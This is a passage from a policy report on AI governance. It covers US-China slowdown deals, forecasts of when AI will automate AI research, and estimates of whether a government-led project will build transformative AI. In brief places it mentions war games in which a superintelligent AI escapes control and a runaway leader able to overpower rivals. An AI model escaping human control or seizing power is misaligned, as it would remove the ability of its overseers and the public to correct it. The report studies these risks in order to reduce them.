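Davidson also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. In the scenario, the United States has about ten times China's AI compute before the deal but less than twice as much in 2040, and China can read all the American research. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the new data centres, China would be much more likely to win the race, and Davidson fears a Chinese win would lead to a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover much more than it increases this risk.

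### Whether the United States and China would agree

Kokotajlo thinks that China's leaders probably don't currently take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously, and expect to overtake the United States in the long run. A deal would appeal to them more if they came to believe that AI was dangerous, or that superintelligence would arrive before they could catch up. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. Americans may worry more about that risk, but a country that is ahead can more easily persuade itself to continue.

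He now wishes *AI 2040* had begun with American regulation. The government could require the leading companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which he guesses now take about half. He thinks this might slow progress by 25–50%. China would gain a little ground, but its developers learn so much from American models and methods that they would slow down too. If he is right, the United States could gain some time to work on alignment without waiting for a treaty.

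His team has run about 100 war games, in which players act as governments and companies during a crisis. The players quite often agree on a drastic shutdown by both countries, though not in most games, and usually only after a superintelligent AI has escaped control. War games are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that agreement could come suddenly and too late. Scher and colleagues propose that countries start with transparency and confidence-building measures, which need less political support, so that the means of inspection are ready if they later decide to stop.

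## How timelines and costs shape who builds transformative AI

Forecasters disagree about how much time governments have to negotiate a slowdown or set up their own project. Published dates for very capable AI range from 2027 to about 2050. If the early dates are right, today's companies will probably build transformative AI in data centres they have already ordered. Later dates would give governments time to step in, but also give other developers time to catch up.

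### What forecasters expect

AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. Its April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), gives dates for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought it 50% likely, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from those that take a person three years to those that take one.

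In November the group gave dates for a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this to happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than his colleagues did, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

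OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In July, users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, expected one kind of general AI in 2028 and another in 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much later date from a panel of experts and a similar one from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

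| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | When they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a target | September 2026 |
| Metaculus | One system that passes a short list of tests | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | One system that passes a harder list, including a physical assembly task | October 2032 | July 2026 |
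| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

Averaging these dates would make little sense. An AI could run a company's AI research while still being worse than a good lawyer at law, so the second milestone could come years before the last. None of the forecasters was asked about transformative AI itself, which depends on how much society changes.

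The dates also depend on different conditions. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, and the median date is 2050 if it does. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so the median without that condition would be later. AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows development, so anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect a later date than the project gives. OpenAI's date is a goal, and a company can choose an ambitious goal to motivate staff or attract investors.

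### What changed in November

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the Metaculus users answered before METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that its models' scores on well-specified tests were rising roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

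METR put the speed-up at 1.3x to 3x and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. The result is a little more credible because it went against the researchers' expectations.

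Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests like these make AI look far more capable than it is in practice. He uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests would predict. METR's study covers only Anthropic, and Naam uses little data from there, so the two findings may not conflict. But if he is right about messy research tasks, a model's test scores could double while a company still needed its human researchers.

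Even forecasters who agree on the method can get very different dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) favour a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. They estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, then extend the trend to the level an automated coder would need.

Suppose uplift is 1.5 today, an automated coder needs an uplift of 5, and uplift minus 1 doubles every six months. Going from 0.5 to 4 takes three doublings, or 18 months. But all three inputs are hard to measure. If uplift today is 1.25, the coder needs 9, and each doubling takes nine months, it takes five doublings, or 45 months.

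Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or would fail if AI took longer. That seems right, since these forecasts can move by about a year in three months.

### How the arrival date affects who builds it

If transformative AI arrives within about three years, today's companies will probably build it, because they already have the researchers, the models and priority access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone has signed compute contracts worth about $800 billion, some of which run until 2036. A new national laboratory would have to buy from the same suppliers and hire from the same small group of experts.

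The US government is still deciding what role it wants. A federal task force announced its existence in October and has 120 days to recommend one, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. If Congress then takes nine months to pass a law, and a new project takes another year to hire staff, vet them and secure its data centres, the project would start work in November 2028. By then, according to AI Futures Project, companies would have had superhuman AI researchers for at least ten months.

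The government could move faster by using emergency powers to take over an existing company, but it would inherit that company's models, safety staff and security weaknesses. A takeover would change who could order a pause, but it wouldn't give researchers better methods to use during one.

If the companies stay in charge, their own rules determine who can order a pause. For example, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company owned by its seven co-founders has 50.1% of the shareholder vote on general matters. An independent trust can elect most of the board. If transformative AI comes early, there is little time to replace such arrangements with public ones.

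If transformative AI arrives later, governments will have more time to act but possibly less motive. The Centre for Future Generations expects that if AI progress slows, governments won't feel enough urgency to take control of leading companies and will limit themselves to regulation and occasional high-level agreements. If progress is fast, they might regulate strictly or form partnerships with companies to beat a rival country. They might also act too slowly, leaving the companies with substantial power over governments.

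Governments are therefore most likely to want their own project when they have the least time to build one. A serious accident could change this if it happened while AI was still fairly weak, because governments would be alarmed while they still had years to respond.

A government could also end up with an AI project when progress is slow. InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* ("If the AI bubble bursts", 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the United States to consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies prove financially unviable in the market. Such a project would begin as a rescue rather than a race, so its managers might find it easier to spend time on alignment. It would still have to compete with companies such as Google that can fund AI from their other businesses.

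Time also lets other developers catch up. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $4 million in five years, even if chips get no cheaper.

But transformative AI may need far more than today's level of ability, and if it arrives late, the number of groups able to build it would depend on what caused the delay. If researchers were missing one important idea, many groups might already own enough chips to use it once somebody published it. If the obstacle was the amount of compute required, only governments and the richest companies could build transformative AI, even in 2045.

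### Arrival date and speed

When AI begins to do AI research and how fast it progresses afterward are separate questions. Suppose companies get superhuman AI researchers in 2027, but AI takes another four years to become capable of takeover. A government alarmed by the first milestone has until 2031 to respond. If the first milestone comes in 2033 and the second three months later, the government has six more years to prepare but hardly any time to react.

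Preparation matters most in the second case, because a government would need laws, inspectors and secure data centres in place before it had clear evidence that they were necessary. In the first case, it could learn from the early systems and change its plans.

Companies are trying to speed up AI development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI. He says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this, and he concludes that it won't slow frontier development unilaterally.

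Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If a new generation takes 12 months to develop, a three-month wait makes that 15 months, or 25% longer. If AI has cut development to two months, the same wait makes it five, or two and a half times as long. The rule would therefore slow development most, proportionally, when progress was fastest. Companies could weaken it by making each generation a bigger step, or by carrying on with the previous model during the wait.

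### Whether a single project is inevitable

Some people want governments to merge the Western projects soon because they think only one will be left eventually, and that designing it well would be better than letting it happen by accident. Forethought agrees that good design would be better than accident, but not that only one project will be left. It considers whether the cost of training, a leader that nobody can catch, or national security might push towards one project.

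#### The cost of training

If each generation of AI costs several times as much as the last, eventually only one developer may be able to afford the next one. Forethought argues that a second developer still has a reason to enter when total revenue is more than twice the cost of training, because half the revenue would cover that cost.

Suppose training costs $100 billion and customers will spend $250 billion on the resulting AI. A single developer makes a profit of $150 billion. If a second developer trains an equally good model and they split the customers, each has revenue of $125 billion and a profit of $25 billion. A third developer would reduce each one's revenue to about $83 billion, which is less than the cost of training, so the third developer stays out.

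Two developers make $50 billion between them, while one alone would have made $150 billion. A single project would avoid paying for the same training twice, but that saving doesn't stop the second company from entering. Forethought adds that competition could produce enough innovation to justify the extra cost, and that antitrust law discourages monopolies.

The example assumes that competition doesn't lower prices. If a price war cut total revenue to $180 billion, each company would take in $90 billion and lose $10 billion. A company that expected this wouldn't enter, so revenue of twice the cost may not be enough to attract a second company.

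Anthropic's accounts allow a rough comparison with real spending. The last column uses a minimum estimate of training costs, so the true ratios could be lower.

| Period | Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute for training, research and internal use | Revenue divided by the training and research figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.16 billion | $1.02 billion | At least $1.20 billion | 1.0 |
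| January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $2.38 billion | At least $5.93 billion | 2.7 |

One company's revenue in 2026 was well over twice its training bill. The ratio falls to 2.3 after subtracting the cost of serving customers, and to 1.8 after also subtracting partner fees and marketing, but not researchers' pay. OpenAI and Google have their own customers, so the market already supports several developers. The ratio also nearly tripled in a year. Training became much more expensive, but revenue grew faster, which left more room for competitors.

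This may not last. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. If two-thirds of that goes to training and research, as in early 2026, training and research will cost about $68 billion a year. For a market to support two such developers, their combined revenue, minus the cost of serving customers, would have to be at least $136 billion a year.

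Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that the company's growth slowed from 147% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and that demand for its products may be nearing saturation.

Anthropic can't cancel most of its largest contracts, so weak sales might force it to merge with a competitor or sell its compute to one. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. If revenue stayed at the second-quarter rate of about $46 billion a year and Anthropic had no other costs, that cash would cover the gap between revenue and the $103 billion compute bill for a little over two years. Disappointing revenue could therefore reduce the number of companies in the market even if training costs stop rising.

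Regulation can have a similar effect by adding fixed costs. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford them and start-ups can't. In the example with $250 billion of revenue, rules that added $30 billion to each developer's costs would leave room for only one developer. Audits cost far less, so they would probably remove few developers at the frontier. They could matter much more for companies that adapt small models, which are the companies Sacks was worried about.

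#### A leader that nobody can catch

AI that does AI research could give the leading company a growing advantage. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its AI begins to make its research five times as fast. By the time the second company reaches the same point, the leader has made 15 months' worth of ordinary progress. If the gap became large enough, the leader might be able to overpower everyone else, and only its project would matter.

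Forethought takes this danger very seriously but thinks governments could prevent it. Outside overseers could monitor how the leader trains and uses its AI. Governments might also require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, so that it couldn't keep the benefits to itself.

A third measure would require the leader to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as its best model. The Centre for Future Generations cites 12- to 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, so a tenfold gap equals 10 or 11 months of ordinary progress. If AI made everyone's research five times as fast, competitors could make that much progress in about two months.

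This would help prevent a runaway leader, but it would also limit how long the leader could pause for alignment work. Two months is at the bottom of Greenblatt's range for Plan C. A government that wanted to prevent both takeover and domination by one company would probably have to combine weight-sharing with a common speed limit. It would also have to adopt these rules before the leader became too powerful to regulate, which is much harder if AI arrives early.

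#### National security

Governments may decide that transformative AI is too important to leave to companies. Forethought argues that governments could get what they need through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies. The American record so far supports this.

### How far the US government has moved

In a government-led project, the government controls training and acquires the finished model. The Trump administration has taken several steps towards more involvement in AI, but none meets both conditions for the most advanced AI.

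The earliest was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to train AI models for research. The government would own and control these models, so in a narrow sense this is a government-led AI project. But it is meant to speed up science, and the most capable general models still come from companies.

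In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department later labelled the company a supply-chain risk instead. The threat concerned the terms on which the government could use a finished model and left training decisions with Anthropic, but it showed that officials were willing to consider forcing a company to cooperate.

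Some companies have offered closer ties themselves. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a report that Sam Altman had floated the idea that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity. A 5% stake would let the funds benefit from a company's profits but not decide what it trains.

The companies that signed the voluntary White House accord promised to try to prevent their AI from breaking into systems in unintended ways, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. Under a schedule the government and the companies set on 3 December, each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord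 on Thursday* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October, is preparing a report on the government's role. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside officials including the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It coordinates federal policy and will recommend better ways to respond to AI incidents under existing powers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it won't act as an AI research laboratory.

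The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's job as coordinating law enforcement and protecting American AI from misuse, including by foreign states.

| Step | Would the government decide when training starts and stops? | Would it acquire the finished model? |
|---|---|---|
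| Genesis Mission | Yes, for its own scientific models | Yes, for those models |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | No | It would have forced wider access to one |
| A 5% public stake | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | No |
| Justice Department task force | No | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | It could block training | No |

Amodei's proposal goes further on the first condition than anything the administration has done for frontier AI. It would let the government block a training run but leave the company owning the model. The power to stop training matters more for alignment than ownership does, so such a law could provide one of the main benefits of a government-led project while several companies continued to compete.

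Congress passed no new AI laws in the 11 weeks after Amodei first called for them in September. That could change when Democrats take control in 2027. They argue that rapid AI development demands action, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Trump would still have to sign any law, or Congress would have to override his veto. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and an administration that thinks this way may find a national project easier to justify than a pause.

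### How China compares

China has also relied mainly on companies. The Centre for Future Generations describes the government's aim as building national champions and gaining strategic leadership, rather than committing fully to AGI. The government supports these companies with public money, including state-backed compute clusters. The Centre does not describe a government-led project, although the Chinese state could probably take control of its companies faster than the American government could.

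Chinese developers also affect how widely AI spreads. The Government Office for Science describes China as the leader in open-weight systems. If Chinese companies keep releasing strong models, transformative AI that arrives late is more likely to involve many developers. This would become less likely if the Chinese government merged those companies and kept their models secret.

### Early and late arrival with few or many developers

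The number of developers and the arrival date affect alignment in different ways. In the table, "early" means arrival within about three years. The table is based on the assumption that progress speeds up once AI does AI research. Slower progress would make both early cases less dangerous.

| Arrival | Developers at the frontier | Who probably builds it | What happens to alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
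| Early | Few | One to three of today's companies, perhaps under emergency government control | The leader may be able to pause for a few months, but must rely on methods that are nearly ready. A few managers or officials decide whether to pause, and few outsiders can check their reasons. |
| Early | Many | Today's companies in a close race | A company that pauses alone soon falls behind, and there is little time to negotiate a common limit. Researchers have the least time, and each extra developer is another chance of failure. |
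| Late | Few | A government-led or international project, or the few companies that can afford the compute | Researchers have years to test methods, and governments can set up security and inspections first. The main dangers are that everyone relies on the same flawed method and that too few people hold power. |
| Late | Many | Companies and governments in several countries, and possibly users of open-weight models | Researchers have years to work, and more teams can find mistakes or share solutions. But agreements are harder to enforce, and safety may depend on how carefully the least cautious developer acts. |

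## How likely each development model is

The most structured forecast of who will build very powerful AI gives a US government-led project about a one-in-three chance. Eleven people produced it in a three-hour online workshop in 2025. Other forecasts of government control cover different events, so their numbers aren't directly comparable to it. Hardly anyone has tried to forecast whether a few companies or many will be at the frontier.

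### The 2025 forecasting workshop

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, ran the workshop and published the results in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. It invited 26 people, and 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

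The participants had to imagine that a US developer builds the world's first AIR-10 by the end of 2035. AIR-10 is an AI system that makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster. In principle, IAPS could test a system by giving some research teams one week with it and others ten weeks without any AI from after 2022. The system would qualify as AIR-10 if judges who didn't know which teams had used it rated the results as equally good. In November 2026, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.3x to 3x for Anthropic, so AIR-10 would still be a large step, although the two measures aren't identical.

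The participants then estimated the chance that a government-led project would build this system. To count as government-led, a project had to give the US government both control over training and the finished model. A project would not count if the White House could halt a company's training run but never received the model, or if a law made companies hand over a copy of any militarily important model but left them in control of training.

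Participants first gave estimates and reasons on their own. They then saw each other's answers under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and revised their estimates, but they did not have to reach agreement.

The average estimate was 34%, with the forecasters averaging 28% and the policy experts 40%. Both groups were small, so the gap could be due to chance. The experts may also understand better how the government behaves, or they may overrate its role because they have worked for it. The forecasters have good records, but the evidence that such forecasters beat experts comes mostly from questions about the next year.

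The participants were also very unsure. Each gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster who had all the available information. The average range was 11–61%. The discussion didn't narrow these ranges, and it hardly changed the central estimates. Initial estimates explained about 90% of the variation in the final ones. The two people with the lowest final forecasts started out fairly confident, but their ranges widened from 2–16% to 0–35% and from 0–25% to 1–40%.

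### Five forms of government-led project

IAPS also asked about five ways the government could lead the project. The average estimates for the five add up to the 34%.

| Form | How it would work | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs, public or private, in one project | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company voluntarily signs a contract to build AIR-10 for the government | 9% |
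| Government lab | One government lab does the whole project | 4% |
| Nationalisation | One private lab starts the project, then the government transfers it to a government lab that finishes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government uses its legal powers to force one company to build AIR-10 | 3% |

Four participants favoured a consortium because the government wouldn't want to pick a winner among the companies and would want to use expertise from all of them. One added that a consortium might need little public money, so Congress wouldn't have to approve a huge budget. But the companies are rivals and might work together badly. Two participants pointed out that the consortium category is very broad, which partly explains its high share.

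A company might accept a government contract because it is already trying to build the same system and would welcome the funding and legal protection. It might also fear that the government would use force later if it refused. Safety-focused companies could see a contract as a way to influence the project's speed and precautions.

Few participants expected a government lab to develop AGI first, since such labs are far behind the companies in compute and even further behind in talent. A government could get around this by banning private AGI research and hiring the people who lost their jobs. Five participants thought governments would be more likely to legally compel companies to build AGI if a military adversary developed very advanced AI, but two noted that there is little need for compulsion because companies already want to build it.

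Private companies would probably do most of the work in a consortium, under a contract or under compulsion, and these three forms account for 26 of the 34 percentage points. A government-led project would therefore probably begin with the companies' existing models, staff and alignment methods. The form would still matter for alignment, because a consortium could bring several companies' safety researchers together, while a contract with one company would leave researchers at the other companies where they were unless the contractor hired them.

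Some of the categories are narrower than they sound. If the government nationalised a company before the AIR-10 project began, IAPS would count it as a government lab. If the government nationalised the company after training had finished, the project wouldn't count as government-led. Two participants thought the government was more likely to act then, because it might not realise how powerful a model would be until it saw the results. The 4% is therefore not an estimate of how likely the government is to nationalise an AI company.

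If a company signed a contract because officials had threatened it, IAPS would still count the contract as voluntary rather than as legal compulsion. The government's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 could have led to a similar contract if the dispute had been about building a new model.

### Why a government might lead, and why it might not

Three participants thought national security could push the government into leading a project, especially if China seemed close to catching up with the United States. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission on China had already called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. One participant also mentioned the government's long record of developing risky new technologies, though another said it had led fewer such projects since the Cold War.

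The most common objections were about the government's preferences and speed. Four participants expected the government to support private companies rather than replace them, because of pro-market beliefs or a lack of expertise. Four said AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a powerful model after a company had built it.

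AIR-10 may also not alarm officials, because a system that speeds up research inside a company is much less dramatic than one that can design a weapon. One participant wrote, "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention." In that case, the government could still lead the project that builds the first superintelligence after a private company built the first AIR-10. That might still help with alignment, but the government would take over after AI had begun to speed up its own development, when there might be little time left to change course.

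The objection about speed suggests that the estimate should depend heavily on when AIR-10 arrives, but IAPS asked for only one number covering the whole period to 2035. In an invented example, a participant thinks AIR-10 is equally likely to arrive before 2029 or between 2029 and 2035. If they give a government-led project a 20% chance in the early case and 48% in the late one, their overall estimate is 34%. If they instead thought the early case was 80% likely, their estimate would fall to about 26%.

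Between July and late October 2026, Metaculus users moved their date for the easier version of general AI 11 months earlier, to September 2027, and their date for the harder version almost two years earlier, to November 2030. However, the US government has become much more involved in AI since the workshop, including by setting up a task force to decide its role. It isn't clear whether the same 11 people would now give a higher or lower figure than 34%.

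### Who in the government would be in charge

Participants gave a 46% chance that, if a government-led project built the first AIR-10, the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control it rather than a civilian body such as the Department of Energy. The policy experts put the chance of military or intelligence control at 53%, and the forecasters put it at 40%. Combined with the 34% chance of a government-led project, the 46% estimate implies roughly a 16% chance of a military or intelligence project and an 18% chance of a civilian one.

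Four participants reasoned that the government would start such a project mainly to protect national security, so it would put a security agency in charge. Three mentioned the Defense Department's large budget and bipartisan support. The Department of Energy has more high-performance computing and more experience running laboratories with private partners. Participants disagreed about which department would control a project at an Energy Department site if the military assisted.

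One objection to military control is that it might exclude foreign nationals, who make up a substantial part of the staff at leading companies. A project that lost many of its safety researchers when it moved into a secure building would gain control over its training runs but have less of the expertise it needed for alignment.

IAPS later found that agencies of this kind had controlled about 77% of the government-led projects in its historical data, taking a simple average across the classes. Participants hadn't seen that figure, which might have raised their estimates, though the rest of the historical data changed those estimates only slightly.

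### What history suggests

The historical data covered 35 American innovations, including the computer and the atomic bomb. IAPS sorted them into five classes, each similar to AIR-10 in some way.

| Class | What it has in common with AIR-10 | Share that the government led |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI developments | Mostly private research so far, which may continue | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | Uses across the whole economy, so private companies can profit | 40% |
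| Dual-use technologies | Both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | Difficult work with an uncertain payoff | 63% |
| Megaprojects | Very high cost, at least 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |

The plain average of the five shares is 52%. IAPS also gave participants a statistical tool that estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the chance of government leadership, then applied all the features to AIR-10. With the classes weighted equally, it produced an estimate of 59% (90% interval 21–88%). The interval is wide because 35 cases are few for estimating five effects.

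Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing these data. They still finished far below 59%, because most had started low and changed their estimates only a little. Their comments suggest they gave more weight to present conditions, such as the companies' lead and the speed of AI progress, than to projects from decades ago. A participant who relied only on the past AI class would have said 23%.

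That seems reasonable, especially for megaprojects. Governments have often led the most expensive projects because nobody else could pay for them. But 0.1% of US GDP is now about $30 billion, less than OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026. Among the participants who explained their revisions, three still cited megaprojects as a reason for raising their estimates, more than cited any other class.

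A broader list of technologies gives a lower starting point. Of 27.5 important innovations between 1886 and 2023 (some cases count as fractions), the US government controlled about 28%, meaning it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and use. The share is lower even though this test is looser than the one IAPS used, because the list includes technologies such as nanotechnology that IAPS left out for not being purely American, and the US government was less likely to control work that happened partly abroad. IAPS's choice fits the workshop's question better, since the workshop assumed an American developer.

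The 28% also varies with circumstances:

- The share was 35% in wartime or during the Cold War, and 19% in peacetime.
- It was 38% for projects that would cost over a billion dollars today, and 24% for cheaper ones.
- Giving the expensive projects three times as much weight raises the overall share to 31%.

Only about eight of the 27.5 innovations were under US government control, so reclassifying one or two could change these comparisons a lot. Contractors finished 22% of these eight or so, and the government's own staff finished the rest. The workshop participants expected close to the opposite for AI. History may be a poor guide here because today's AI researchers already work for private companies that have the necessary data centres.

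It can also be unclear when a technology counts as invented. These data class the aeroplane as private because the Wright brothers worked independently of the government, but the US government directed much of the aircraft industry in the Second World War. By the same approach, one could say that researchers invented AI decades ago, with the first neural networks, and that a government taking control of AI development in the future wouldn't change its classification. For alignment, the stage that matters is when AI becomes capable of takeover, and no historical list can show who will control it then.

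### Other forecasts of government control

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* contrasts its own figure of 34% with a Metaculus forecast of 13% that a government project will develop the first transformative AI. The forecast appears to come from Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023). By July 2025, the government's share there had risen to 15%, while a for-profit company had 76%. The shares for the six types of group added up to 106%, so a difference of a few points means little.

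On a similar question about AGI, Metaculus users gave a government project an 11% chance in July 2025 and the same chance in late October 2026, despite everything the government had done in between. Only 97 people had forecast on it, and some may not have updated their answers. In December 2024, Metaculus users had given a 12% chance that a nationalised organisation would develop the first AGI. That should be less likely than a government project of any kind, which shows how imprecise these figures are.

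The workshop's 34% and Metaculus's 11–15% may reflect less disagreement than they seem to. Metaculus users chose among types of research group, such as for-profit, government and university. If a company built AIR-10 under a government contract, the workshop would count the project as government-led, but many Metaculus users would probably call the research group for-profit. The workshop gave a combined probability of only 8% to the two forms in which a government lab would finish the work. Adding some consortia in which government labs played a large part would bring that figure close to the one on Metaculus.

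The Metaculus questions don't mention a country, so they should also cover a Chinese government project. That ought to push their figures above the workshop's, which makes the gap harder to explain. Metaculus users and the workshop's participants may simply disagree. Metaculus users are probably more like the workshop's forecasters than its policy experts, and the forecasters gave the lower estimate.

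Metaculus users also expect governments to try to build AGI. Their median date for the launch of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes is February 2028, more than two years before their date for the harder version of general AI. If these forecasts are consistent, users think such a project would probably either reach AGI after the companies do or pay a company to do the work. But the range for the launch date begins in July 2026, which had passed by late October, so some of the forecasts are probably out of date.

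Two more forecasts estimate the chance that the US government will take control of an AI company. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20% for a takeover before 2029. On Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events, the price for a takeover before 2030 implied a 37% chance in March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026). It implied 40% in June, according to Octagon AI, a website that analyses such markets.

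The extra year explains little of the difference. The 20% estimate dates from November 2025 and covers about three years. If the yearly chance of a takeover stayed the same, the chance of one between June 2026 and the end of 2029 would be about 22%. Traders may have been reacting to the government's dispute with Anthropic in February, or the two groups may have defined control differently.

The Kalshi price is also weak evidence because so few people had traded. Octagon AI counted 419 contracts, which would pay out $419 at a dollar each. In April, the price fell from 43% to 34% and returned to 43% two days later, and no news clearly explained either move. A single trader with a few hundred dollars might cause such swings.

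| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS workshop, 2025 | A US government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10, if an American developer is first | By the end of 2035 | 34% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | A government research group develops the first transformative AI | Until 2100 | 15% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | The group that develops the first AGI is part of a government project | Whenever AGI arrives | 11% |
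| Metaculus, November 2025 | The US government takes control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | 20% |
| Kalshi, June 2026 | The US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | 40% |

The government could take over an AI company without leading a project in the workshop's sense. If it seized a small company that makes AI for drones, Kalshi traders who had bet on a takeover would probably win, but the seizure would be little evidence of who will build transformative AI. The government could also lead a project without a takeover, by signing a contract with a willing company, deciding when the company trains AIR-10 and receiving the finished model. The Kalshi price therefore can't confirm the workshop's estimate, even though 40% and 34% are close.

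### What the other 66% covers

The workshop's remaining 66% includes any arrangement that meets only one of the two conditions, or neither, so it isn't the chance that the government stays out of AI. For example, the government might approve every large training run, post inspectors in the data centres and require companies to guard their models like military secrets. The project would still count as private as long as the companies kept the finished models. The 66% also includes cases where the government buys AIR-10 the day after a company finishes it.

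Some of this involvement is fairly likely. In June 2026, Metaculus' *AI labs collaborate at least a little on safety in 2030* listed a 44% chance that, before 2028, the US government would require security clearances for the people leading research on the top models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Even if the companies remained private, such a rule would affect outside checking in many of the same ways as secrecy.

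*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) expects government control to grow gradually. It argues that American companies will probably be among the first to build transformative AI, which will affect national security and the balance of power. Because the US government wants to stay ahead of China, the paper concludes, it will take more control over the companies' direction and ownership where national security is at stake. If this happens gradually, there may be no single date when a private project becomes a government-led one. The workshop needed a yes-or-no definition so that people could give probabilities, but under that definition a project can count as private even when the government has a great deal of control over it.

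The 34% and the 66% also apply only if an American developer builds the first AIR-10 by 2035. If the chance of that were 70%, a hypothetical figure, there would be about a 24% chance that a US government-led project builds it by then and a 46% chance that a private American project does. The remaining 30% would cover a foreign developer building it first, the first AIR-10 arriving after 2035, and nobody ever building one.

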